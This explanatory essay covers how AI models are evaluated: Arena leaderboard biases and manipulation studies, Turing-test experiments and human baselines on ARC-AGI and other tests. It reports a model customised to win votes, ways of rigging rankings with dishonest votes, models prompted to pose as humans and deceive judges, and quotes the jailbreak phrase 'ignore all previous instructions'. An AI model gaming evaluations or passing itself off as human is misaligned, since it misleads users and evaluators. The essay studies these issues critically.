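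Because real variants differ, a developer that privately tests 27 of them also learns which one Arena's visitors like most, and new votes don't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. For other users, the benefit depends on whether they want the same things from a model as Arena's visitors do.

LMArena also denied that it had an "unstated policy" or favoured large companies. Its rules for anonymous tests had been public for more than a year, and it said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. But it promised to state explicitly in future that developers could test several variants. A smaller developer reading the 2024 rules might not have known how much testing was possible.

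### The Llama 4 episode

After the 27 private tests, one Meta model entered the public ranking in second place, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. But this model, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, wasn't the one Meta had released for download. In a statement on 8 April 2025, LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 battle results, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules.

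In November 2026, the downloadable version ranked 260th out of 427. This can't be compared directly with second place, because many stronger models had come out in the meantime. But it also ranked below a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was nearly a year older than Llama 4. Meta had evidently tuned a model to appeal to Arena's visitors in a way that didn't carry over to the downloadable version.

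### Who gets the data?

Battles also give developers information about what people ask and prefer. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some visitors' feedback with developers to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. On the busiest days, up to 34% of the models shown came from OpenAI or Google, about ten times the maximum for the non-profit institute Allen AI.

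LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total in its own statistics. That is close to the count by Singh and colleagues, who listed open-weight models at 29.7% and fully open-source models separately at 8.9%, or 38.6% together. Whether the distribution is fair remains in dispute. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and the largest companies tend to have several of them.

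Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data help by training a model on mixes containing from 0% to 70% Arena data. As the share rose, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard resembles Arena but uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM as the judge, so LMArena objected that the experiment didn't show a gain on the live site.

There is now some evidence that training on Arena votes can raise a model's rank on the live site, at least for images. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained image generators on 5 million of its own votes, combined with scores for how well images met written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place in the live text-to-image ranking. The result doesn't show how much Arena votes would help a text model, or whether people who don't vote on Arena would also prefer the retrained generator.

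### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. Arena's policy of April 2026 covers some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant | Results of private tests go only to the developer, which can withdraw a variant |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, but the site's capacity restricts testing |
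| Retire the same share of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty the most | Mostly equal chances for public models, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| Disclose every retired model | A public list of all retired models |

The last change matters because Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had disappeared from battles without notice, while the official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model gets no new votes, so its score depends on old opponents and questions. Removing it can also affect other models' scores, since they lose a shared opponent.

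Arena originally planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had privately tested more than ten models at once. Since September 2025, it has instead marked the score of every privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after the model's release. A developer that launches a model on Arena before releasing it elsewhere must now confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

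These rules reduce the bias from lucky scores and make another Llama 4 episode less likely, but they do less about unequal access to data. Developers still receive conversation data when they test unreleased models, and up to 80% of battles can include an unreleased model.

Arena also has a financial interest in its relations with developers, because it has sold evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses since September 2025. By June 2026, its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur. This isn't evidence that a customer can buy a better rank. Arena has published its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the votes it keeps private.

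### How few votes can change first place?

Huang and colleagues looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would change the leading model. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes, which would be about two votes in a dataset of 57,000, was enough to put a different model first. Recalculating the scores confirms that the leader changes, but the method can miss smaller sets with the same effect.

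Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried reversing votes. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, they could change which model ranked first by removing five votes or reversing three. They chose these votes for their influence, and random changes barely affected the overall order.

They then applied a stricter test, in which a model had to move ahead by more than the margins of error. This took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. The small numbers were therefore mainly a result of the top two models being almost tied, which is a good reason to report a range of possible ranks instead of a single winner.

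MT-Bench, a smaller comparison dataset, was much more stable. Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader. Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench is probably more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. A larger lead also takes more votes to overturn, whoever the judges are.

Arena's text ranking now has far more votes than the datasets in these studies, but the leading models' scores are still close. A 7-point lead corresponds to a difference of about one percentage point in win rate. For a model with 14,000 votes, reversing the results of about 140 would change its win rate by that much.

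### Deliberate manipulation

A person who wants to promote a model can add votes as well as reverse them. Huang and colleagues cite research by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred added votes changed the top of the ranking. In November 2026, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three kinds of manipulation on a public dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes and 55 models:

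- Dishonest votes, including votes on battles between other models, moved a model up by as many as 20 places.
- Choosing questions that suited a model, for example in a language it handled well, also produced large gains.
- Submitting extra copies of other models moved a model up by as many as 15 places, though one to seven was more typical.

Each method could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. The largest gains required many added votes, and the researchers allowed up to 10,000, or about 10% of the dataset. A rise of two or three places required less than 2% of the dataset.

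Votes about other models matter because of how the Bradley–Terry model combines results. Fleisig and colleagues explain this with the Borda count, an election method that gives candidates points for every rival ranked below them. When all pairs of models meet equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks them in order of their average win rate. Suppose B beats A in 52% of their battles, so B ranks first. A third model, C, then joins, and A beats it 90% of the time while B beats it only 70% of the time. The average win rates become

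A: (48% + 90%) / 2 = 69%

B: (52% + 70%) / 2 = 61%

A now ranks first, although voters still prefer B when they compare the two directly. This can also happen without manipulation, since every new model changes the set of opponents.

Hiding the models' names only partly protects against dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues could identify the open-weight model behind an answer with more than 80% precision, and did better than chance with proprietary models.

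Arena limits repeated prompts, discards conversations in which visitors try to discover a model's name, and since September 2025 has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. These filters should stop crude attempts to manipulate the rankings. They are less likely to catch someone who votes honestly most of the time, or whose questions are all in one language. Fleisig and colleagues didn't test the live site, so it isn't known how many of their added votes Arena would have removed. The live site also has about 90 times as many text votes as their dataset, which makes an established model's ranking harder to change, though the ranking of a new model with 1,000 votes is easier to change.

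A site can defend its rankings without having to identify dishonest people. It can limit the number of near-identical models, balance the languages and subjects that count towards the overall score, and check whether the ranking changes when it leaves out a family of models.

### What does a vote measure if nobody checks the facts?

Even honest voters can choose an answer with false claims, because checking them takes time. In July 2026, Arena acknowledged this problem and added an optional ranking that accounts for factual accuracy.

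For this ranking, software picks a random sample of battles and extracts the claims that can be checked on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average estimate wins the factual comparison, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. By default, the combined score gives these results a weight of 25% and visitors' votes 75%. An answer that makes no factual claims doesn't lose for that reason, but visitors can still vote against it if it is unhelpful.

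Arena used AI agents to check more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and rated 87% of the claims as true. Answers contained about five claims each, so this rate implies roughly two false claims for every three answers. The agents can make mistakes, although Arena adjusted their estimates using examples with verified labels.

Models that scored well with visitors were only slightly more factual. As Arena gave more weight to accuracy, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. A user who needs reliable facts might therefore choose a model other than the default ranking's leader. A high rank also doesn't show that a model is aligned, since people can like an answer that misleads them.

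Style control doesn't solve this problem, because a short, plain answer can be as wrong as a long one. Votes on difficult questions may be better informed if the people asking know the subject. In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, but only 5.5% of prompts qualify, so its scores have wider margins of error. Arena also classifies the prompt rather than the voter, so a student can paste in a question that only a specialist could judge and still vote on the answers.

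Automating the votes has its own drawbacks. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company began ranking models in July 2026 with reward models, which learn from millions of visitors' votes to predict which answer people will prefer. If visitors tend to reward confident mistakes, a reward model can learn to do the same. General-purpose LLMs can judge answers without learning from these votes, but Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

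## What does it show when people mistake a model for a person?

Arena visitors choose the better of two answers, whereas judges in a Turing test question hidden partners, called witnesses, and try to identify the person. Turing proposed the game in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Researchers now run it with hundreds of people recruited online, and in one such experiment judges picked a model as the human far more often than they picked the real person.

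### One witness or two

In the two-party version, a judge chats with one witness and then says whether it was a person. Researchers report the pass rate, the share of judges who say "human". This rate depends heavily on how suspicious the judges are. Any model would score 100% with judges who believe everyone is human. Judges also don't know how many of the witnesses are machines, and they can only compare a witness with their own idea of how people write.

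In the three-party version, the judge chats with a person and a model at the same time, knows that exactly one of them is human, and has to decide which. A judge's general suspicion no longer matters much, because it applies to both equally. The judge can also compare the model's answers with the person's. Researchers report the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the model as the human. The judges' accuracy is 100% minus the win rate, so a win rate of 50% means they do no better than chance.

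### From open games to controlled studies

The largest test was a public game, *Human or Not* (2023), in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or one of several language models. Players guessed correctly which it was 68% of the time overall but only 60% when the partner was a bot, according to *Who are you?* (2026).

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, also began with an open online game and tried many prompts. With the best prompt, GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of 855 games, while human witnesses passed in 66%. When many prompts are tried, the best score can be partly luck, as with private variants on Arena, so Jones and Bergen needed to test again in new games.

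*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) recruited 500 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group served as human witnesses. The other four each judged one type of witness, either GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a person, or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Each participant played one five-minute game. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% and ELIZA 22%. They recognised real people as human only 67% of the time.

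Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's result as a pass because it was not significantly different from 50%. But real people did significantly better than GPT-4, which makes 50% a generous standard for a two-party test. Suppose each judge had met GPT-4 and a person together, formed a separate verdict on each at the same rates, and tossed a coin whenever the two verdicts matched. GPT-4 would have won

0.54 × 0.33 + ½(0.54 × 0.67 + 0.46 × 0.33) ≈ 0.44

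or about 44% of the games.

The published version of the paper, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), adds a replication with undergraduates. The undergraduates judged GPT-4o, given the same prompt, to be human 77% of the time and real people to be human 71% of the time.

### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party version, first reported in the 2025 preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The published paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports on 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant was scheduled to play eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges saw both conversations on a split screen and had up to five minutes. The software delayed the models' messages according to length so that speed wouldn't give them away. The median game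 lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages.

Some models received a short prompt that told them to convince the judge they were human. Others also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Across 1,023 games, the models won at these rates:

| Model and prompt | Prolific | Undergraduates | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% | 69.2% | 73% |
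| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 64.7% | 45.4% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 47.1% | 26.4% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1% | 27.7% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 18.3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4% | 16.7% | 21% |

### What a rate above 50% means

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its 254 games. If the judges had been guessing, its win rate would have fallen within about six points of 50% in 95% of repetitions. The actual rate was far outside that range, so the judges were not guessing. Something in the conversations distinguished the model from the people, and the judges took it as a sign of being human. Reversing all their verdicts would have identified the real person 73% of the time.

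Strictly speaking, then, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the people it competed with. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could count as failing a test of indistinguishability, but reply that people differ too, and one of two real people might also seem more human than the other. A model can win by matching the judges' expectations of a person better than most people do.

A rate close to 50% is harder to interpret. Among undergraduates, LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games, or 45.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 36% to 55%, so the judges' true accuracy could have been as high as 64%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to address this problem. Judges picked the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, which shows that the experiment could detect a large difference between a machine and a person. It could still have missed a small one.

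Some researchers have counted a model as passing if judges mistake it for a person at least 30% of the time. This threshold comes from Turing's 1950 forecast that, in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, came close with 27.4% among judges recruited on Prolific, which is a good reason not to use the 30% threshold.

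### How much depends on the prompt?

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36% and LLaMa's from 56% to 38%. Judges talked to models with and without the persona, so differences between judges probably don't explain the drop. A Turing test therefore measures a model together with its instructions. GPT-4o's 21% win rate doesn't show that it is worse at imitation than GPT-4.5, because only GPT-4.5 was also tested with the persona. In the earlier two-party test, GPT-4o had a persona, and judges took it for a person 77% of the time.

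In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) object that a persona may succeed through social engineering. They compare it to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in a 2014 competition. That pose may have made judges more forgiving of the chatbot's limited conversation. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that an LLM without any would identify itself as an AI.

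The three-party design weakens the Goostman objection, because an excuse for bad answers doesn't make a witness seem more human than the person it is compared with. But the contest was still uneven, since nobody coached the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Giving some of the human witnesses the same persona could test this.

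In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. A Finnish experiment with a newer model, described in Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers asked the model to write its own prompt, then used the result with ChatGPT 5.2. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes short, casual messages, sometimes forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly validation.

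Segersven and Henttonen preregistered a prediction that judges would identify the model, because Finnish is scarce in training data and its spoken form differs greatly from its written one. In 36 three-party games, the final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The model could evidently produce a usable persona when prompted, but the researchers didn't test it without one, so it is unknown how much the prompt helped. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, which removed a possible clue.

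The sample was also small. Judges were right in 52% of the games they decided, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 69%.

### Does more time help the judges?

Five minutes leaves room for only a few questions, so Jones and Bergen preregistered a replication in which every game lasted 15 minutes. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

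GPT-5's lower rate might come from the longer games or from the change of model. The comparison is cleaner for LLaMa because the model, persona and marketplace stayed the same. Its win rate on Prolific fell from 64.7% to 55.6%. At this sample size, the drop could reflect chance or a real benefit from the extra time. Judges with 15 minutes still couldn't reliably find the person, and neither could judges in the Finnish games, which lasted from 30 to 100 minutes.

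Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result in a laboratory. With no time limit, 36 of 37 judges (97%) correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, after an average of about 14 minutes. The researchers attribute other studies' results to the five-minute limit, but their own data don't show that time made the difference. The length of a game didn't predict whether the judge was right, although with only one wrong verdict there was little variation to predict.

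The prompt is a more likely explanation for GPT-4-Turbo's failure than the test's 15-minute length. Temtsin and colleagues told the model to use formal language but make frequent grammatical errors. They also told it to pause before answering, which a language model can't do by itself, whereas Jones and Bergen built the delay into their software. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model. The experiment shows that this model failed with this prompt, but Jones and Bergen's results show that 15 minutes isn't enough to expose every model.

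Temtsin and colleagues also used Turing's human benchmark. In his original game, a man pretends to be a woman and a judge tries to tell him from a real woman. The machine passes if judges do no better against it than against the man. In the laboratory, 16 of 37 judges (43%) identified the man. Jones and Bergen's judges were right against GPT-4.5 with the persona 27% of the time. This is a loose comparison because the two groups of participants differed, but GPT-4.5, which passed Jones and Bergen's test, would not obviously fail by Turing's own benchmark.

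### Who the judges were

Undergraduates were better than Prolific participants at telling each of the six AI witnesses from a human. They often shared a campus with the human witness, so they could ask about lunch spots or current slang. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. But the two groups differed in age and had different human witnesses. A model is easier to identify when the human witness gives better answers, so the undergraduates' advantage may have come partly from how well undergraduates answered as witnesses.

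Judges who reported knowledge of LLMs or frequent chatbot use weren't consistently more accurate. The samples contained few specialists, though, so experts might still do better. Jones and Bergen didn't recruit experts, reward correct verdicts or tell judges after each game whether they had been right. Each of these might improve accuracy. They also didn't offer human witnesses a bonus for being convincing, and a model can easily beat a bored witness who types one-word replies. The 73% is therefore a result for ordinary people with little at stake.

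### What judges looked for

In the five-minute three-party games, judges made small talk about jobs or daily life in 61% of conversations and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%).

The most accurate judges typed something strange or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

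The clues judges use to tell a model from a person can also become outdated. In Jones and Bergen's two-party study, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. In the three-party study, asking about them was among the least effective strategies. Both the models and the study design had changed, so the comparison can't show why.

In a Finnish study, sixteen of the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, in 23 rounds of questions. They were right in 2 rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Looking for known weaknesses of LLMs worked somewhat better. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result depends partly on how well judges understand what current models can do.

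### Reading a conversation instead of having one

People often come across a suspected bot in someone else's conversation, where they can't ask it anything. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed 109 undergraduates 50 transcripts each, from a set of 500 from Jones and Bergen's open game. The readers were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the judges who had held the conversations. The readers judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 78% of cases, and real people to be human in 58%.

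The readers probably found the task harder because they couldn't ask questions, but they were students and the original judges had come through social media, so the gap may partly reflect who took part. Readers also judged longer transcripts less accurately. Rathi and colleagues think this is because the original judges could stop early, so the short conversations were often ones in which the witness had quickly given itself away.

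Models of the time did even worse on the same transcripts. GPT-4's accuracy was 36.4% and GPT-3.5's was 31.4%, although both always identified ELIZA. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58% when it judged 50 transcripts in sequence with its earlier verdicts still in its context.

Newer models do better on a related task. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), a model sees two dialogues and must pick the one in which both speakers are human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time and GPT 5.5 about 76%. Part of the improvement may come from the format, since choosing between two dialogues, like the three-party test, avoids bias towards one answer.

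In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people told human from machine in spoken dialogues with 73% accuracy. Nine AI judges averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%. Several of the AI judges labelled most dialogues as human. A forced choice between two dialogues would have prevented this bias.

### Intelligence or humanlikeness?

Turing argued that if we can't tell a machine from a person in conversation, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. The three-party results make this argument hard to defend. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it can solve problems far beyond a 1960s chatbot. GPT-4.5 roughly doubled its win rate when researchers told it to use slang and act shy, but this is very unlikely to have made it much more intelligent.

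Showing knowledge can make a witness seem less human. Judges who chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate, so a model has to hide much of what it can do to pass as a person. Some judges chose the chatbot ELIZA because it was unhelpful, including one who explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

Jones and Bergen therefore prefer to call the Turing test a measure of humanlikeness. More precisely, it measures how much a witness resembles the judge's idea of a person and differs from their idea of an AI. Both ideas change as people get used to chatbots. People were easy to recognise when machines were poor at conversation, but judges in the two-party study mistook a third of the real people for machines.

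Intelligence still matters, however. A witness has to follow an unpredictable conversation and give plausible answers, and ELIZA's rules weren't enough for that. Jones and Bergen argue that a model can't pass through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than real people do, though it can fail for superficial reasons. Their argument is strongest when the human witnesses make an effort. Passing is then some evidence of conversational ability, though a model may still fail only because its prompt was bad.

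Segersven and Henttonen propose a narrower reading, that the test measures whether a witness can pass as a member of a particular social group. They cite an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or training. A model that passes with American students may therefore fail with another group. Passing also doesn't show that a model would make the same choices as people in psychological or economic tasks, which researchers study separately.

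The results are more directly relevant to deception. Judges in these experiments knew they might be talking to a machine and were trying to catch it. People who chat with strangers online usually aren't trying to catch a machine, so Jones and Bergen regard their two-party results as a likely lower bound on how often a model could deceive people in ordinary life. But the researchers told the models to pose as people. A high win rate is therefore evidence that a model can deceive someone in a short chat when told to, but it doesn't show whether the model would do so without being asked.

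## How are people and models compared on the same task?

Researchers can give people and models the same task and compare the results directly, without relying on a judge's beliefs as a Turing test does. They may want to know who scores higher or whether the model behaves as people do, and a model can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, most people's first answer to Wason's original number puzzle was wrong. A model that always found the rule at once would outscore them but would be a poor stand-in for them in a psychology experiment.

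### What a human baseline needs

A model's score of 70% is hard to interpret unless readers know what people score on the same test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI developers should publish when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. A developer that uses a human baseline should describe the people, how it recruited them and how it elicited their performance. It should also report how well they did and explain how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

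Companies often claim that a model scores above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were, according to McCaslin and colleagues, who cite Wei and colleagues (2025). Beating first-year students on a virology test is very different from beating virologists. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. Many of the recommended details were included inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still have a poor baseline.

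For a fair comparison, people and models need the same instructions, practice, time, tools, incentives and number of attempts. Where these differ, researchers should at least work out which side benefits. For example, someone with a 60% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt will solve it 84% of the time with two attempts and 94% with three.

### ARC-AGI-2: is human level 60% or 100%?

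The ARC-AGI tests, now run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consist of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people in person, in 90-minute sessions. Participants earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. When the test came out, Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, reported a human average of 60%. Yet ARC Prize (2025) also announced that at least two people had solved every task within two attempts, the number it allows AI systems. The same testing programme therefore produced several figures that someone could call human performance:

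| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 60% | Average score of the human panel, as reported at launch |
| 62% | Successful attempts among all 13,405, including attempts at grids that the final test left out |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual grids, apparently for the selected tasks only |
| 75% | Successful attempts when the researchers grouped the results by task |
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved |

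Part of the spread comes from how researchers combine the attempts. Suppose two people try one task and both solve it, while ten people try another and five solve it. Averaging the two tasks' success rates gives 75%, but pooling all the attempts gives 7 successes out of 12, or 58%.

The 100% figure is a result of selection, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. About nine or ten people tried each task, ARC Prize says. If ten people try a task that only one person in ten can solve, the chance that at least two of them succeed is

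1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

The test can therefore include tasks that most people would fail.

A group can also solve far more tasks than any of its members. If ten people each solve a random 60% of the tasks, about 99.8% of the tasks will have at least two solvers. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the tasks that real people solve overlap more than this, but a score of 100% still describes what the panel achieved together.

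Online participants gave a similar result on the original ARC puzzles. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited through CloudResearch tried each task, with three attempts each. Nearly all the tasks (98.8%) were solved by at least one person, and more than 90% were solved by at least three. A crowd works well for showing that a puzzle is solvable, since one correct solution is enough. Measuring what a typical person can do is harder, because the result depends on who takes part and how hard they try.

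Whether AI has reached human level on ARC-AGI-2 depends on whether it is compared with the average person or with the human panel as a whole. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private tasks, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. That score is well above the average person's and below the whole panel's.

The comparison also favours AI because participants had no special training, whereas competitors built their systems for this test. General-purpose models may also have been trained on ARC material. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the prompt to the correct ARC colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the training data contained plenty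 of ARC material.

### ARC-AGI-3: comparing first attempts

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games, each with several levels. Players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. The foundation tested people at a centre in San Francisco, where participants can't easily ask a chatbot for help. The paper reports 486 participants across 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

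The foundation matched some conditions closely and others only loosely:

| Condition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The available actions, but no rules or goal | The same |
| Practice | One attempt at each game, but about nine games per session | Private games, though developers may have trained on similar ones |
| Limit | A prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a cut-off at 30 | Five times the human baseline number of actions on each level |
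| Memory | Their own | Depends on the software around the model |
| Incentive | $115 to $140, plus $5 per game solved | None |

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and a model takes *a* actions, the model scores

(*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the model doesn't complete counts as zero.

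The baseline *h* is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't affect it. In the 25 public games, participants completed the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who played one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. A typical participant would therefore score well below 100%, even though people can solve every game. The foundation also designed the public games to be easier than the private ones it uses for official scores.

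The baseline was originally the second-best player's result, but ARC Prize switched to the median after finding that a lucky early choice could decide the second-best result. This change and a higher cap on each level together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

Models have improved quickly on these games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, but again only in a special set-up.

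### Lacking an ability or failing to show it

A test-taker can fail because they lack the ability or because something kept them from showing it. Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The other harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

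An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test because the software discarded its reasoning after every action, as The Decoder explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when the software kept its reasoning. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the result shows that the model's failure in this game wasn't due to a lack of ability. ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one provider so that it can compare models fairly. Both positions are reasonable, because a standard set-up is better for ranking models and a tailored one is better for finding out what a model can do.

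A tailored set-up can also make a model look more capable than it is. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 after studying three public games. In a variant of another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but in a different game it scored 0.0% either way. The first result shows the model could play the game with the right support. The second suggests that some of that success came from strategies the researchers had built into the harness, which didn't suit every game.

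People can also fail to show an ability they have. Some ARC-AGI-3 participants rushed through the games and abandoned hard ones to look for easier ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the $5 bonus. The foundation excluded their sessions. Counting them as failures would have made the games look harder for people than they are. But excluding people for low effort requires judgement, since someone who gives up quickly may have found the game too difficult. Even after the exclusions, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, against a limit of 20 minutes, so some participants might have succeeded if they had continued.

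Success is usually stronger evidence that a test-taker has an ability than failure is that they lack it, provided they haven't seen the answers. Researchers therefore need to make similar allowances for people and models. If they remove unmotivated people but test a model in software that erases its memory, the comparison favours people. It favours the model if they try ten set-ups for it and keep the best, but give people one unpaid attempt.

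### How much can twelve people show?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, compared 18 models with people on questions about four kinds of awareness, such as recognising the limits of one's own knowledge and understanding what others believe. The full test has 14,381 questions, far too many for a person, so the human participants answered 153. There were three groups of 12:

| Test-takers | Score out of 100 |
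|---|---|
| Best model | 66.8 |
| Engineers | 66.7 |
| PhD students | 65.8 |
| High-school students | 62.7 |
| Median model | 57.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best model surpasses human averages overall. Its lead of 0.1 points over the engineers can't support this conclusion for engineers in general. If individual engineers' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average for 12 engineers has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.2 points. Reducing that to ±0.1 would take about 9,600 engineers.

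The choice of questions adds further uncertainty. The best model scored 66.8 on the questions that people answered but 66.1 on the full test, a difference seven times its lead over the engineers. The full test includes types of questions that people didn't answer, so part of this difference may come from the types of questions rather than from chance.

The comparison also sets the best of 18 models against the average of 12 people, a problem that more participants wouldn't solve. The top score in a large group of models is partly luck, as it is when a developer tests many variants on Arena. The best engineer may well have beaten the best model. When Li and colleagues looked at 13 separate abilities, the highest model score exceeded all three human averages on nine, but the median model's score did so on only one.

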